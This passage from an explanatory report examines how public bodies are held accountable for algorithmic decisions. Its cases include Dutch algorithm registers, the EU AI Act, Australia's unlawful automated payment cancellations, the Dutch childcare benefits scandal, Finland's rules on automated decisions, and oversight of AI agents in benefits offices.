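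These parents would have had little reason to complain about software that led to an offer of help, so an ombudsman might never have heard of the problem. Even after the Court's report, the agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), which draws on the newspaper de Volkskrant.

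The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) reported in 2023 that 71 per cent of its recommendations led a minister or state secretary to act. That is a good record for a body that can't give orders, although a minister can act on a recommendation without solving the problem. Members of parliament can use the Court's work to press ministers for further action. In *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026), the Court answered written questions from parliament's digital affairs committee about its audits of several ministries.

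### What a register gives outsiders

An algorithm register shows outsiders that a system exists, what it is for and which body is responsible for it. A claimant's adviser can then ask whether the benefits office used the tool in her client's case, and a journalist can name the tool when requesting its test results. A good entry offers much more, such as the technical documents, process descriptions and bias analysis that Amsterdam published for Slimme Check ("smart check"), an algorithm that indicated which benefit applications deserved closer investigation.

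Such entries seem to be unusual. The Auditdienst Rijk, the Dutch central government's internal audit service, examined 37 register entries from ten national bodies. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that these bodies nearly always filled in the administrative fields properly but had more trouble with the fields that explain the system. The impact assessment field was empty in two-thirds of the entries. Under "considerations", the bodies listed almost only advantages. Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

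Software from outside suppliers is especially likely to go unregistered. Five of the ten bodies had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and it was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register them. The invented benefits office bought its tool, so the office and the supplier might each assume that the other had registered it.

Even a complete entry depends on how the public body classifies its system. In early 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens counted only 25 high-risk AI systems among about 700 entries in the Dutch register. It linked the low number to uncertainty about which algorithms meet the legal definition of AI. The incentives Irrgang describes may also explain part of it, but it's impossible to tell how much from the count alone.

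The audit service also looked at how eight national bodies used the government's Algoritmekader, a collection of the rules and advice that apply to algorithms. Six barely knew about it beforehand. Only three could largely show that their algorithm complied with data protection law. If an outsider had asked the other five for proof, even officials who wanted to help could have given only an incomplete answer.

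### Rights assessments and access to documents

The AI Act gives outside authorities more to work with than a register entry. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment has to describe:

- how the body will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do them;
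- how people will oversee it;
- what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The public body sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks whether AI systems on the market comply with the Act. The body does not have to wait for approval. It must update the assessment if it considers that one of these elements has changed, so a change it does not notice will not prompt an update. When the June update brought back the arrears fault in the earlier example, a regulator would still have held a document describing the repaired version.

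Article 77 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request any documents that the Act requires for a high-risk system, if they need them for their work. If the documents don't show whether the system has breached someone's rights, these authorities can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. Testing matters because records can be incomplete. For example, nobody tracked errors in Avola, so its documents would not have shown an error rate, but a test might have.

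Market surveillance authorities have wider access, including to the data that developers used to train and test a system. They can see source code only if other methods have proved insufficient and they need it to judge whether the system complies. Public bodies must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, with a summary of the rights assessment. Entries on policing and migration go into a non-public section.

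The postponement to December 2027 also applies to Article 27, and public bodies may need the time. The Dutch association of municipalities, VNG (2025), wrote that municipalities still had to work out procedures for rights assessments, EU registration and supervision, and that they needed more staff, expertise and money to take the new duties seriously.

### Councils that rarely discuss algorithms

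The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that the AI Act does not settle when public bodies must involve elected representatives or what to tell them. Complying with the Act therefore does not ensure that representatives are involved. The regulator's surveys for its 2024 report suggest that Dutch municipalities often tell representatives very little.

In a survey of 85 municipal organisations, 28 per cent were sure they had an overview of their algorithms and AI systems. About 26 per cent shared such an overview with the council and other overseers, or could do so on request. Only 11 per cent had received findings or recommendations about AI from these overseers in the previous three years. One respondent asked why the survey mentioned the council at all, and whether involving it would soon be a legal duty.

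The regulator also surveyed 27 councillors. Three-quarters agreed that their councils did not really discuss algorithms and AI, and many said they lacked the knowledge to do so. The sample is very small. Councillors interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply, so the real figure could be higher.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens argues that choices about AI can be political even when municipalities treat them as technical. For example, if the council never discusses how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful grants, the supplier may decide this when it sets the benefits tool's threshold. One councillor seemed to doubt that the council should be involved, on the view that officials carry out policy and the council should judge how well they do it, not which instruments they use. This view has some merit, since few councillors would want to vote on the office's spreadsheet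 software.

Councillors can ask about this without understanding the software. They could ask how many of the tool's recommendations staff overrode last quarter and why, or when somebody last checked a sample of the recommendations staff accepted. Some municipalities make such questions easier. One told the regulator that its proposals to the council include a paragraph on any algorithm it used to prepare the proposal or will use to carry it out.

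Local audit offices could investigate on the council's behalf, but fewer than one in ten of the 35 that replied had published research on algorithms in the previous five years, although more than half considered themselves competent to do it. Many could afford only one or two studies a year on any subject. If such an office studied one algorithm a year and its municipality used ten, it would need a decade to examine them all. Councils also set audit offices' budgets, and any increase uses money that could pay for services.

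### Australia's automated cancellations

In 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman published two reports on a system that automatically cancelled unemployment payments. Like Robodebt, the system applied fixed rules and did not learn from data. The reports show that an outside body can establish a great deal when it chooses to investigate, but that it still depends on the agencies' records for some of its findings.

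Australian job seekers have to complete tasks such as attending appointments. Someone who repeatedly fails to do so without a reasonable excuse can lose her payment, and she then has to wait four weeks and apply again. Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose the relevant penalty in such cases. Parliament then changed *must* to *may*, so officials had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. For instance, someone who missed a morning appointment but came in later that day might keep her payment.

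Nobody changed the software when the word "must" was removed, so it still cancelled a person's payment as soon as an official recorded that they had no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces this to assumptions inside the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which set the policy. DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia, which makes the payments, asked what removing "must" would change, and DEWR replied that it did not expect any changes to processes.

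Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR received draft legal advice in March 2024 and paused this type of cancellation that July. It did not tell the Ombudsman until late November, 14 months after the lawyers' warning. The pause did not fully work. After the head of the department ordered it, 45 more people received automatic cancellations under a related provision.

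By July 2024 the system had made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. They were in a poor position to complain, because someone who had missed appointments would probably think a letter saying so was correct, and would not know that an official should also have considered her circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that Services Australia did not explain penalties well enough in writing. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with 16 per cent of people using the employment service.

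The Ombudsman could answer some questions much more firmly than others:

| Question | The Ombudsman's answer |
|---|---|
| Were the cancellations lawful? | No |
| Would the agencies' quality checks have found the error? | Probably not, because the agencies assumed that the automation followed the law |
| Does DEWR consult properly when laws change? | It supplied no evidence of its procedures, so he could not be satisfied that it does |
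| How did Services Australia conclude that nothing had to change? | He found an email from DEWR about a meeting, but no record of Services Australia's own reasoning |
| Do DEWR's software tests compare the system with the law? | He could not be sure that they do |
| Should DEWR have paused cancellations in September 2023? | Unclear, but it knew enough to act by March 2024 |
| Does DEWR effectively oversee the private companies that set job seekers' tasks? | He could not be sure that it does |

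He could show that the cancellations were unlawful by comparing the law's wording with what the system did. When an answer depended on the agencies' records of their own conduct, he sometimes had to report that they had not supplied any such records.

The Ombudsman recommended that DEWR not resume these cancellations until it had corrected the errors. By 1 December 2025, the agencies had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each on average. The Ombudsman considered DEWR's approach to compensation unfair because people who wanted to claim more had to find old records to correct the department's mistake. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it.

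The government also announced A$44 million to deal with problems in the system, most of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). Officials were already part of this process, so hiring more of them will help only if the software waits for them to decide whether a cancellation is justified.

### Whether close links weaken independence

Because outside bodies rely on agencies for records, linking them closely to those agencies could make oversight worse. The argument goes like this:

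1. An outside body can judge a system only with information that the public body or its supplier holds.
2. Unless it can get that information for itself, it sees what officials choose to hand over.
3. Officials have reasons to hand over what makes them look good.
4. The closer the working relationship, the more the outside body relies on those officials' goodwill, and the more it stands to lose by criticising them.
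5. Closely linked overseers therefore see what the public body wants them to see, and their reports make that picture more believable.

Robodebt supports much of this, since officials misled the Ombudsman and ministers then cited his report to defend the scheme.

Some information is available outside the public body, such as claimants' payslips and the text of laws. Even when officials are honest, an overseer who relies on what they say will share their mistakes. Until September 2023, DEWR could not have told the Ombudsman about the unlawful cancellations, because its own staff had not noticed them.

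These cases give less support to the claim that closeness makes overseers reluctant to criticise. DEWR's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025), an internal briefing, shows that the department had the Ombudsman's draft and was preparing its response in July 2025, before he published the report in August. Seeing a draft lets a department correct factual errors, but it also lets it argue for milder wording. In the published report, the Ombudsman still called the agencies' actions contrary to law and said that DEWR appeared to have left job seekers to bear the risk of its delay.

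The Auditdienst Rijk is even closer to the bodies it examines, because it is part of the same government. The interior ministry, which is responsible for the Algoritmekader, commissioned the auditors' studies of the framework and the register. The auditors nevertheless reported that staff hardly used the framework. These examples don't prove that closeness is harmless, because a blunt report is easier to notice than one that an auditor toned down.

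The argument is strongest as a warning against depending on a public body's goodwill. An overseer can have regular contact with a body without depending on its goodwill, but the alternatives cost money, take time or reduce privacy.

*Direct access to records* lets an auditor check the original documents instead of a summary. Suppose a local audit office wants to reassess 200 of the benefits office's refusals. Experienced caseworkers would need about 133 hours. Outsiders who don't know the benefit might need twice as long, which would cost about €26,700 at €100 an hour. One Dutch local audit office told the regulator that it had €30,000 a year for all its investigations. More people would also read claimants' private records, so the auditors would need strict limits on how they used them. Persoonlijk begeleiden shows how easily notes that staff make for one purpose can become available for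 another.

*Separate reporting lines* mean that the auditor answers to the council or parliament, which also sets her budget, so the head of the benefits office can't suppress her findings or cut her funding. But staff may be more guarded with someone whose report will become public, and the office may learn about a fault later. If the auditor kept the arrears problem to herself for three months while she finished her report, office A would wrongly refuse another 120 people. She could avoid this by warning the head at once and publishing her findings later, as long as the head couldn't use the warning to delay publication.

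When several bodies oversee the same AI tool, officials find it harder to control what all of them see. But overlap takes up public bodies' time, since officials may have to answer similar questions from an auditor, an ombudsman and two regulators. Each overseer may also assume that another is examining the tool. Dutch regulators try to limit these problems through a joint forum on algorithms and AI, which met more than ten times between May 2023 and early 2025. The meetings also take up staff time, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens already had too little of it.

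In Australia, overlapping reporting channels gave the Ombudsman a second source on the unlawful cancellations. The head of DEWR wrote to him about them on 4 December 2024, and two days later the national body for welfare charities contacted his office with the same concern. He would therefore have heard about them that week even if the department had said nothing.

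## Who answers when a link is missing

A tribunal can overturn a wrongful refusal without deciding whose fault it was, but a council or parliament usually wants to know. The person who is easy to blame, the person who deserves blame and the person who can put things right may be three different people. An accountability gap exists when harm has occurred and nobody can properly make anyone answer for it. Philosophers and social scientists have described several failures that can create or hide such a gap.

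### Four kinds of failure

The political theorist Dennis Thompson has written since 1980 about the problem of many hands, which is that it can be hard to identify who is responsible for an organisation's results. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts this but doesn't conclude that nobody is responsible. He holds a person responsible if her actions or omissions helped to cause the outcome and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He also rejects some common excuses. An official can't say that a colleague would have done the same, because every colleague could say so and then nobody would be responsible. A senior official can't plead ignorance of a particular error if she should have known that errors of that kind were likely.

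Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they shut off pumps that the reactor needed for cooling. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble.

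A responsibility gap is different because nobody deserves the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that traditional ideas of responsibility don't work for machines that learn, because their makers and users can't fully predict what the machines will do. He thought society would have to accept this gap or stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that the gap in blame is only one of four. People may also become unable to explain their decisions to each other, citizens may be unable to get an explanation from a public body, and designers or users may not recognise their duty to prevent harm.

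The newest of the four terms is "ethics sink". Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use it for a responsibility gap that people overlook because they treat the AI system as if it could bear the responsibility. They accept "the system decided" as an answer and stop asking who is responsible.

| Failure | Who deserves blame | Where the blame goes |
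|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several people, each for a part | Often to nobody |
| Moral crumple zone | Mainly people further from the case | To the operator |
| Responsibility gap | Nobody, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the harm | To nobody, or to a scapegoat |
| Ethics sink | Perhaps someone, but nobody looks | To the AI system |

### One refusal in three offices

Suppose a woman applies for housing support just after her employer has given her five months of back pay. The AI tool still misreads back pay and recommends refusal. She receives a refusal letter in each of three offices, which are identical except that each lacks a different link.

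In the *silent office*, caseworkers can override the tool, but nobody collects their reasons. They have been correcting arrears cases for a year, but the woman's caseworker is short of time and misses hers.

In the *locked office*, the caseworker whose name is at the bottom of the letter reads the payslip and sees that the tool is wrong. The software lets her add a comment but not change the result. She has reported the fault to the head of the office, who hasn't acted.

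The *closed office* collects reasons for overrides, and its head has known about the fault for months. Caseworkers can correct the fault when they notice it, but the woman's caseworker missed it. The letter doesn't mention the tool, show how the office calculated her income or explain how to appeal. When a councillor asks about refusals, the office replies that "the system assesses income automatically".

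| Office | Who is easy to blame | Who deserves blame | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | The caseworker | The head, for using a tool without any way to learn about its errors; the caseworker too, if she had time to check | The caseworker can reopen this claim; the head could prevent others but doesn't know about them |
| Locked | The caseworker | The head, who left her to sign decisions she couldn't change | The head |
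| Closed | "The system" | The head, who knew about the fault and kept quiet | The head, or a tribunal if the woman finds out that she can appeal |

The silent office has a problem of many hands. Its head can truthfully say nobody told her about arrears, but by Thompson's standard this doesn't excuse her, because anyone running such a tool should expect some errors. The locked office has made its caseworker a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The closed office has an ethics sink, because its reply to the councillor names nobody the council could question.

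None of the three has a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because someone could have found the fault by testing a few claims with arrears. A real gap might arise if the tool kept learning from new claims and one week started refusing people whose employers had changed their payroll software. If the office had tested and monitored the tool sensibly, perhaps nobody would deserve blame for that week's refusals. That excuse would get weaker each week the office failed to check the tool's results. Even in the first week, the head would owe the council an explanation and the claimants their money, since neither duty depends on her being at fault.

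The head of a small office can usually fix whatever goes wrong, but in a national benefits system, one ministry may write the rules, another may run the payments and a court may have approved what they do.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two committees of the Dutch House of Representatives investigated how the tax authority came to treat thousands of parents as fraudsters. The first committee's report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), established what ministers and senior officials had known, but the committee's remit left out junior officials and the use of risk profiles. The second committee's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("blind to people and the law"), also examined legislation, data, parliament and the courts.

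Childcare allowance began in 2005. The tax authority's benefits department paid it in advance and reclaimed it from parents who turned out not to be entitled to it. The social affairs ministry was responsible for the policy. The Council of State, which advises on bills and is the highest court for benefit disputes, had recommended a hardship clause that would allow exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, essentially because the department had to handle so many payments that it should work like a machine. Parliament passed the law without the clause.

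The law did not specify the consequences for parents who made a small mistake. In 2009 the tax authority asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, about parents who had not paid their own share of the childcare costs. He advised a reduced allowance and an individual assessment, though he thought a stricter reading of the law could be argued. The authority chose the stricter reading and reclaimed the whole allowance. It later did the same for administrative errors, such as a missing signature. The document describing this choice doesn't make clear who made it.

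Marseille, a law professor, gave the committee an example of how the authority's "all or nothing" approach affected parents. In it, a parent receives a €10,000 allowance and can't account for €100, which is 10 per cent of her own contribution. The authority could have reclaimed 10 per cent of the allowance, or €1,000, but it reclaimed all €10,000. Over the standard 24 months, she would repay about €417 a month instead of €42.

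The courts could have stopped this but instead made it harder to change. The Council of State upheld the approach for years, and in December 2012 one of its rulings led the state secretary for finance, Frans Weekers, to drop a milder plan for one group of parents. Officials came to believe that only a new law could help. The Council reversed its position in October 2019, although the legislation had not changed.

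### The risk model and the handling of files

In 2013 Dutch media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim other benefits. Ministers demanded tougher action, and the tax authority began checking more applications before paying. A self-learning model flagged applications as suspicious, using examples of correct and incorrect applications and several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority later found that the model had processed data in an improper and discriminatory way from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

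Officials then checked the selected applications by hand and could ask for more documents. This review did not protect parents from the model's bias, which nobody could see in a single file.

A separate team, known by its Dutch initials as CAF, investigated childcare organisations suspected of fraud. When CAF suspected an organisation, the benefits department could stop the allowances of all parents who used it before examining any of them individually. Senior officials assumed, without any figures to support it, that 80 per cent of these parents were in the wrong and 20 per cent were not. In 2015 they noted that they should raise this "dilemma" with politicians. The item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared.

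The best-known investigation, CAF 11, affected 232 families who used the same childminding agency. The department asked the families for evidence but did not say which documents were missing or wrong, so the families could hardly challenge its decisions. The department also had a financial reason to find errors, because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that amount every year by reducing incorrect benefit awards.

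Parents whom officials accused of "malice or gross negligence" could not get an affordable repayment plan. Between 2012 and 2019 officials applied this label to about 25,000 to 35,000 people. In a later random check, 94 per cent of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. An official memo from 2016 proposed clearing 7,000 requests for repayment plans by applying the label, without verification, to every parent who owed more than €3,000. The committee could not say what became of the proposal.

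DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes what this meant for one couple. The authority demanded €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. With penalties, their debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. In all, courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though that total doesn't show how many would have stayed at home if their parents had not been in debt.

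### The legal warning and the ministers

Sandra Palmen, the benefits department's technical coordinator, spent four months investigating CAF 11 for the department's management team. In March 2017 she sent the team a memo that set out the department's errors and recommended compensating the parents. The managers discussed it the next day but chose to keep investigating parents one by one. Nobody filed the memo with the records of the team's meetings.

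Eric Wiebes, then state secretary for finance, did not hear about the memo. In June 2019 officials included it in a factsheet for his successor, Menno Snel, and briefly discussed the factsheet with him. They then prepared a new set of thirteen factsheets that left out the memo, and the 2020 inquiry could not establish who was responsible. Parliament received the memo in October 2020 without its most important passages. It got the full text that December, after someone read the missing passages aloud at a public hearing.

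Ministers had other warnings. In late 2014 officials told Wiebes that reclaiming whole allowances could cause parents serious financial problems, and he supported reclaiming only the contribution they had failed to pay. Officials at the social affairs ministry did not want to change the rules, and his own officials did not raise the matter again. In September 2014 Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, had told parliament that the state secretary for finance would have to find a solution for parents facing large demands. Contact was also poor below ministerial level. The official who became head of childcare policy in 2016 did not speak to the head of the benefits department for two years.

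In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a critical report on CAF 11 and recommended compensation. A month later Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called "idiotic". He and Snel treated CAF 11 as an isolated case. By the summer of 2019 Snel knew that other groups had similar problems, but he let the authority keep collecting their debts by force until parliament insisted in November that it stop.

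### What the algorithm caused

The model in the scandal did discriminate, but most of what happened to parents after it selected them came from law and policy.

| What parents experienced | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Non-Dutch applicants were at greater risk of a check | The risk model, and the people who chose its indicators |
| Whole groups lost their payments before anyone examined their files | Officials' policy towards suspected childcare organisations |
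| A small error cost a whole year's allowance | The tax authority's reading of the law, upheld by the courts |
| Nobody could make an exception for hardship | The 2005 law |
| Parents could not get affordable repayment plans | Officials' use of the "malice or gross negligence" label |

An invented example shows the difference between the first row and the third. Two groups of 1,000 parents each contain only parents who received €10,000. A biased model selects 100 parents from one group and 50 from the other, and officials find a small error in one in five of the selected files. Twenty parents in the first group and ten in the second must repay everything, a total of €300,000. A fair model that selected 75 parents from each group would lead to 15 demands in each, for the same total. If the authority kept the biased model but reclaimed only a tenth of each allowance, the total would fall to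 €30,000, but the first group would still pay twice as much as the second. Parents needed a fair model to end the discrimination in selection and a different rule to prevent most of the financial ruin.

Nobody can divide the real harm this neatly. The first committee did not investigate the model. The CAF investigations started from suspicions about childcare organisations, so parents could lose their allowance without the model selecting them. The 2024 inquiry also found that the government had made matters worse by sharing unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores.

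The problem of many hands describes the scandal best. The 2020 inquiry found a culture of separate responsibilities in which nobody took the lead in ending the disproportionate treatment. A responsibility gap is much harder to find, because officials had the State Advocate's advice, the Ombudsman's report and Palmen's memo, and people had chosen to use nationality as an indicator. The inquiries also give little sign of an ethics sink, since ministers mostly blamed officials for not informing them and did not blame the software. Frontline staff did not become a moral crumple zone either. For years the blame fell on the parents, whom Elish's concept doesn't cover because they weren't operating anything.

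### Consequences and compensation

The cabinet resigned in January 2021. That month, prosecutors decided they could not bring discrimination charges against the tax authority or its officials, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). The authority's director general had earlier promised three officials that nobody would be disciplined and that their statements to investigators would stay out of their personnel files, NL Times reported in *Tax office promised workers wouldn't be punished for ethnic profiling* (2020), citing the broadcaster RTL Nieuws. Such promises make it easier to learn from mistakes but weaken accountability.

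Thompson's work helps explain why a collective resignation may not satisfy people. If only the organisation is responsible, he argues, all its members are equally to blame or all are excused, whatever each did. In this case, ministers who had nothing to do with childcare allowance left office with those who had ignored warnings. Thompson makes a similar criticism of the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its chairs later said naming people would have torn the commission apart.

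Putting things right has also proved difficult. The cabinet's formal response to the first inquiry, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), included a decree on quickly paying victims a flat sum, which was €30,000. Three years later, victims were still complaining about delays, and of 722 families who had asked for help with children in care, 23 had their children back at home. The government has also paid people who were not victims, at least 20,000 of them according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), which draws on the newspaper NRC's interviews and internal documents. At €30,000 each, that would be €600 million.

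A government that checks every case carefully before paying will make fewer mistaken payments but keep real victims waiting. Better records would have made this choice easier. In the random check of "malice or gross negligence" labels, some labels were judged unjustified because officials had not properly recorded why they applied them.

In December 2024 the government put Palmen in charge of compensation as a junior finance minister, according to DutchNews.nl's *Former civil servant takes over child benefit scandal portfolio* (2024). The post gave her the authority to act on the problem she had described in her memo more than seven years earlier.

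### Whether AI or the organisation creates the gap

Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks result from how people design technology and institutions, and that introducing AI doesn't make them inevitable. They start from the idea that a bureaucracy is legitimate only if people can trace its decisions to officials who answer to elected representatives. Officials can be held responsible partly because they care about losing their job, rank or freedom. An AI system can't be held responsible in this way, because someone can alter it, copy it or delete its memory at any time, so responsibility for its results has to stay with people.

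Officials can oversee an AI system even when nobody understands how it works inside. Schmitz and Bryson point out that managers don't know what goes on in their employees' heads either, yet can judge their work. An official can likewise compare what goes into an AI system with what comes out. She doesn't have to understand a neural network to see that a payslip shows five months' pay. People decide whether she has the payslip, the time to read it and the power to correct the result. On this view, a public body that leaves nobody responsible has been negligent and can't blame the technology.

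Schmitz and Bryson turn this into a Moral Agency Framework with three requirements, which would apply to the benefits office as follows:

1. *Keep clear and just human lines of accountability.* Every part of the process, including the supplier's work, falls under someone who can make real choices about it and may face consequences. The locked office fails because its caseworker faces the consequences without having the choice.
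2. *Make sure that people can verify that the system works correctly.* Caseworkers can compare its recommendations with payslips, and someone tests it on different types of claim. The silent office fails the second half of this.
3. *Introduce AI only where it doesn't damage legitimacy or stewardship.* Legitimacy here means carrying out the law faithfully, and stewardship means preserving the state's long-term ability to serve the public. An office that dismissed most of its experienced caseworkers might apply the rules faster but have nobody left who could recognise a bad one.

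The Dutch scandal supports the central claim because the hardship clause, the all-or-nothing rule and the treatment of Palmen's memo had nothing to do with machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme also supports it, because it applied a fixed rule rather than machine learning.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that bureaucracies had such gaps long before AI, but think AI adds to the problem because learning systems can be opaque and hard to predict, which gives the people involved new and sometimes valid excuses. With the Dutch risk model, for example, no official could verify a fraud risk score by reading one file. Schmitz and Bryson write that people can always evaluate a system's function in a bureaucracy, because laws and decisions are written for humans to read. That seems too confident for predictions about individuals, because checking them often requires statistics from many cases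 and some knowledge of what later happened. Schmitz and Bryson could consistently reply that their second requirement would then forbid the model, but they would be conceding that some kinds of AI make the gap harder to avoid.

The problem of many hands also applies to design. A cabinet, a parliament, tax officials and judges shaped the Dutch rules over fifteen years, and it isn't clear who chose the all-or-nothing approach. Thompson accepts that looking for an organisation's original designers may fail for this reason. He proposes instead to give particular people the job of monitoring how the organisation works and making or recommending changes. If they neglect that job, everyone will know whom to blame. They need to be both independent and knowledgeable, and he admits that these can conflict, because people often learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. His solution also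 involves more people, though their duties would be more precisely defined than those of most officials.

Schmitz and Bryson's framework is a theoretical proposal, and they do not test it on a working public body. It also offers little guidance for cases where everyone in the line of accountability knows their role but performs it badly, as several Dutch ministers and officials did.

### When a contract cuts the chain

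A supplier is outside the chain that runs from voters through ministers to caseworkers. Its duties to the public body are set out in a contract, and it may owe claimants nothing. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, consider software whose designer has put other goals ahead of the public body's. They argue that if citizens are entitled to answers from the official who uses the software but not from its developer, the official is answerable only formally. A caseworker may honestly explain that she followed the tool's recommendation because it is usually right, but be unable to say why it mistook a payment of arrears for a monthly wage.

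Ordinary terms in a contract can have this effect without anyone intending it:

| What the contract says | What happens after the wrongful refusal |
|---|---|
| Test results are confidential | The head can't show an ombudsman how often the tool fails on arrears |
| The supplier may update the tool without notice | Nobody in the office knows that a fault has come back |
| The supplier has three months to repair a fault | At 40 a month, the office may wrongly refuse another 120 people, unless it stops using the tool for such claims |
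| The supplier compensates the office for faults | The office recovers money, and the claimant may get neither a payment nor an explanation |

The last term gives the supplier a reason to avoid faults and determines which of the two organisations bears the cost, but it does not ensure accountability. A supplier could pay in full under a confidential settlement without the council ever learning what had gone wrong.

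A public body has the best chance of changing these terms before it signs. It could require advance notice of updates, access to test results by type of claim, records that link each recommendation to the version of the tool that produced it, and help with any official inquiry. It also needs a realistic way to leave the contract. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a government that depends on one provider is vulnerable if the provider goes bankrupt, loses interest in the product or uses that dependence as leverage. A small council may not be able to win such terms alone, and interviewees in British councils said they depended on their vendors.

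Suppliers can reasonably object that publishing everything would expose trade secrets or help people cheat the system. Loi and Spielkamp distinguish openness to the public from openness to auditors, and argue that either can contribute to public accountability. An auditor could examine the benefits tool's test data in confidence and publish her conclusions. This works only if the contract gives her access and she is free to report what she finds.

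If suppliers answered to parliament directly, a committee would learn more because it could question the engineer who wrote the rule about monthly wages. But the head of the office could then refer every difficult question to the supplier, which did not decide to use its tool on people with no other source of housing support. The head would remain responsible if the contract instead obliged the supplier to give her whatever she needs to answer the committee.

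### Finland's answer for automated decisions

Finland's constitution makes civil servants responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions, but its tax administration was issuing decisions without any person handling the case. In November 2019 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, concluded that this practice lacked an adequate basis in law. One of her objections was that it left unclear which official was answerable for an automated decision.

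Parliament responded by adding general rules to the Administrative Procedure Act and the Act on Information Management in Public Administration, which took effect on 1 May 2023. A public authority may now decide a case automatically only if the case needs no individual judgement or a person has already made the judgements it needs. People must write the system's rules on the basis of the law, so the authority can't use systems that learn their own rules from data. The authority must tell the person concerned that it decided the case automatically and, in most cases, let them ask for a free review, which it can't automate.

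The amendments address the missing official by assigning responsibility earlier. Before an authority starts using an automated process, it must document the rules, test them, arrange quality checks and take a formal decision that introduces the process and assigns responsibility for it. A taxpayer who receives an unlawful decision may still find that no official looked at her case, but an ombudsman can find out who was responsible for the rule that decided it. This is more useful than just naming a senior official, because the record connects the responsible official to something she had the power to change.

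Finland's 2023 rules would not cover the invented benefits office, because a caseworker signs every decision there. A Finnish authority could stay outside the rules by having a caseworker approve each recommendation after glancing at it for a few seconds, and she would be the official answerable for every refusal she signed.

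## AI agents that act between reviews

Public bodies are starting to use AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. At most of those steps, no official looks at the file, even as briefly as a caseworker who glances at a refusal before signing it. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), a working group of government officials at the OECD explains that a person sets an agent's goal and boundaries instead of directing each step. The officials think agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

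### Episodic and continuous oversight

Oversight is episodic when people examine a system at set moments, such as approval before launch, a new version or a yearly audit. It is continuous when someone follows the system's behaviour while it runs and can step in at any time. An analyst who checks results each week and can suspend the system provides continuous oversight, even without approving every step.

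Periodic review suits a system that keeps behaving as it did when tested. The office's original tool misread arrears in the same way every time until the supplier changed it, so a good test could have exposed the fault. An agent chooses its steps case by case, and its behaviour can change when someone connects it to another database. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) concludes that agents require people to monitor and intervene during operation instead of evaluating results afterwards.

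Findings about one kind of AI may not apply to another. Of 91 highly cited papers on AI in government, 41 per cent drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. Studies of risk scores and fixed benefit rules therefore provide only indirect evidence about agents.

### An agent in the benefits office

Suppose the invented benefits office uses an agent to gather records for each of the 4,000 monthly claims, write to the roughly 1,000 claimants whose documents are incomplete, and close the file of any claimant who doesn't reply within 14 days. Caseworkers still decide every claim that reaches them.

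In a normal week, 30 people don't reply because they have found work or given up. Caseworkers used to phone before closing a file, so they reached people who had moved since applying. The agent writes only to the address on the form, so each week another 15 people never receive the letter, and the agent closes their files too. Over a year, 780 people lose their claims this way, even though the agent has followed its instructions.

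| Level | What people there no longer see |
|---|---|
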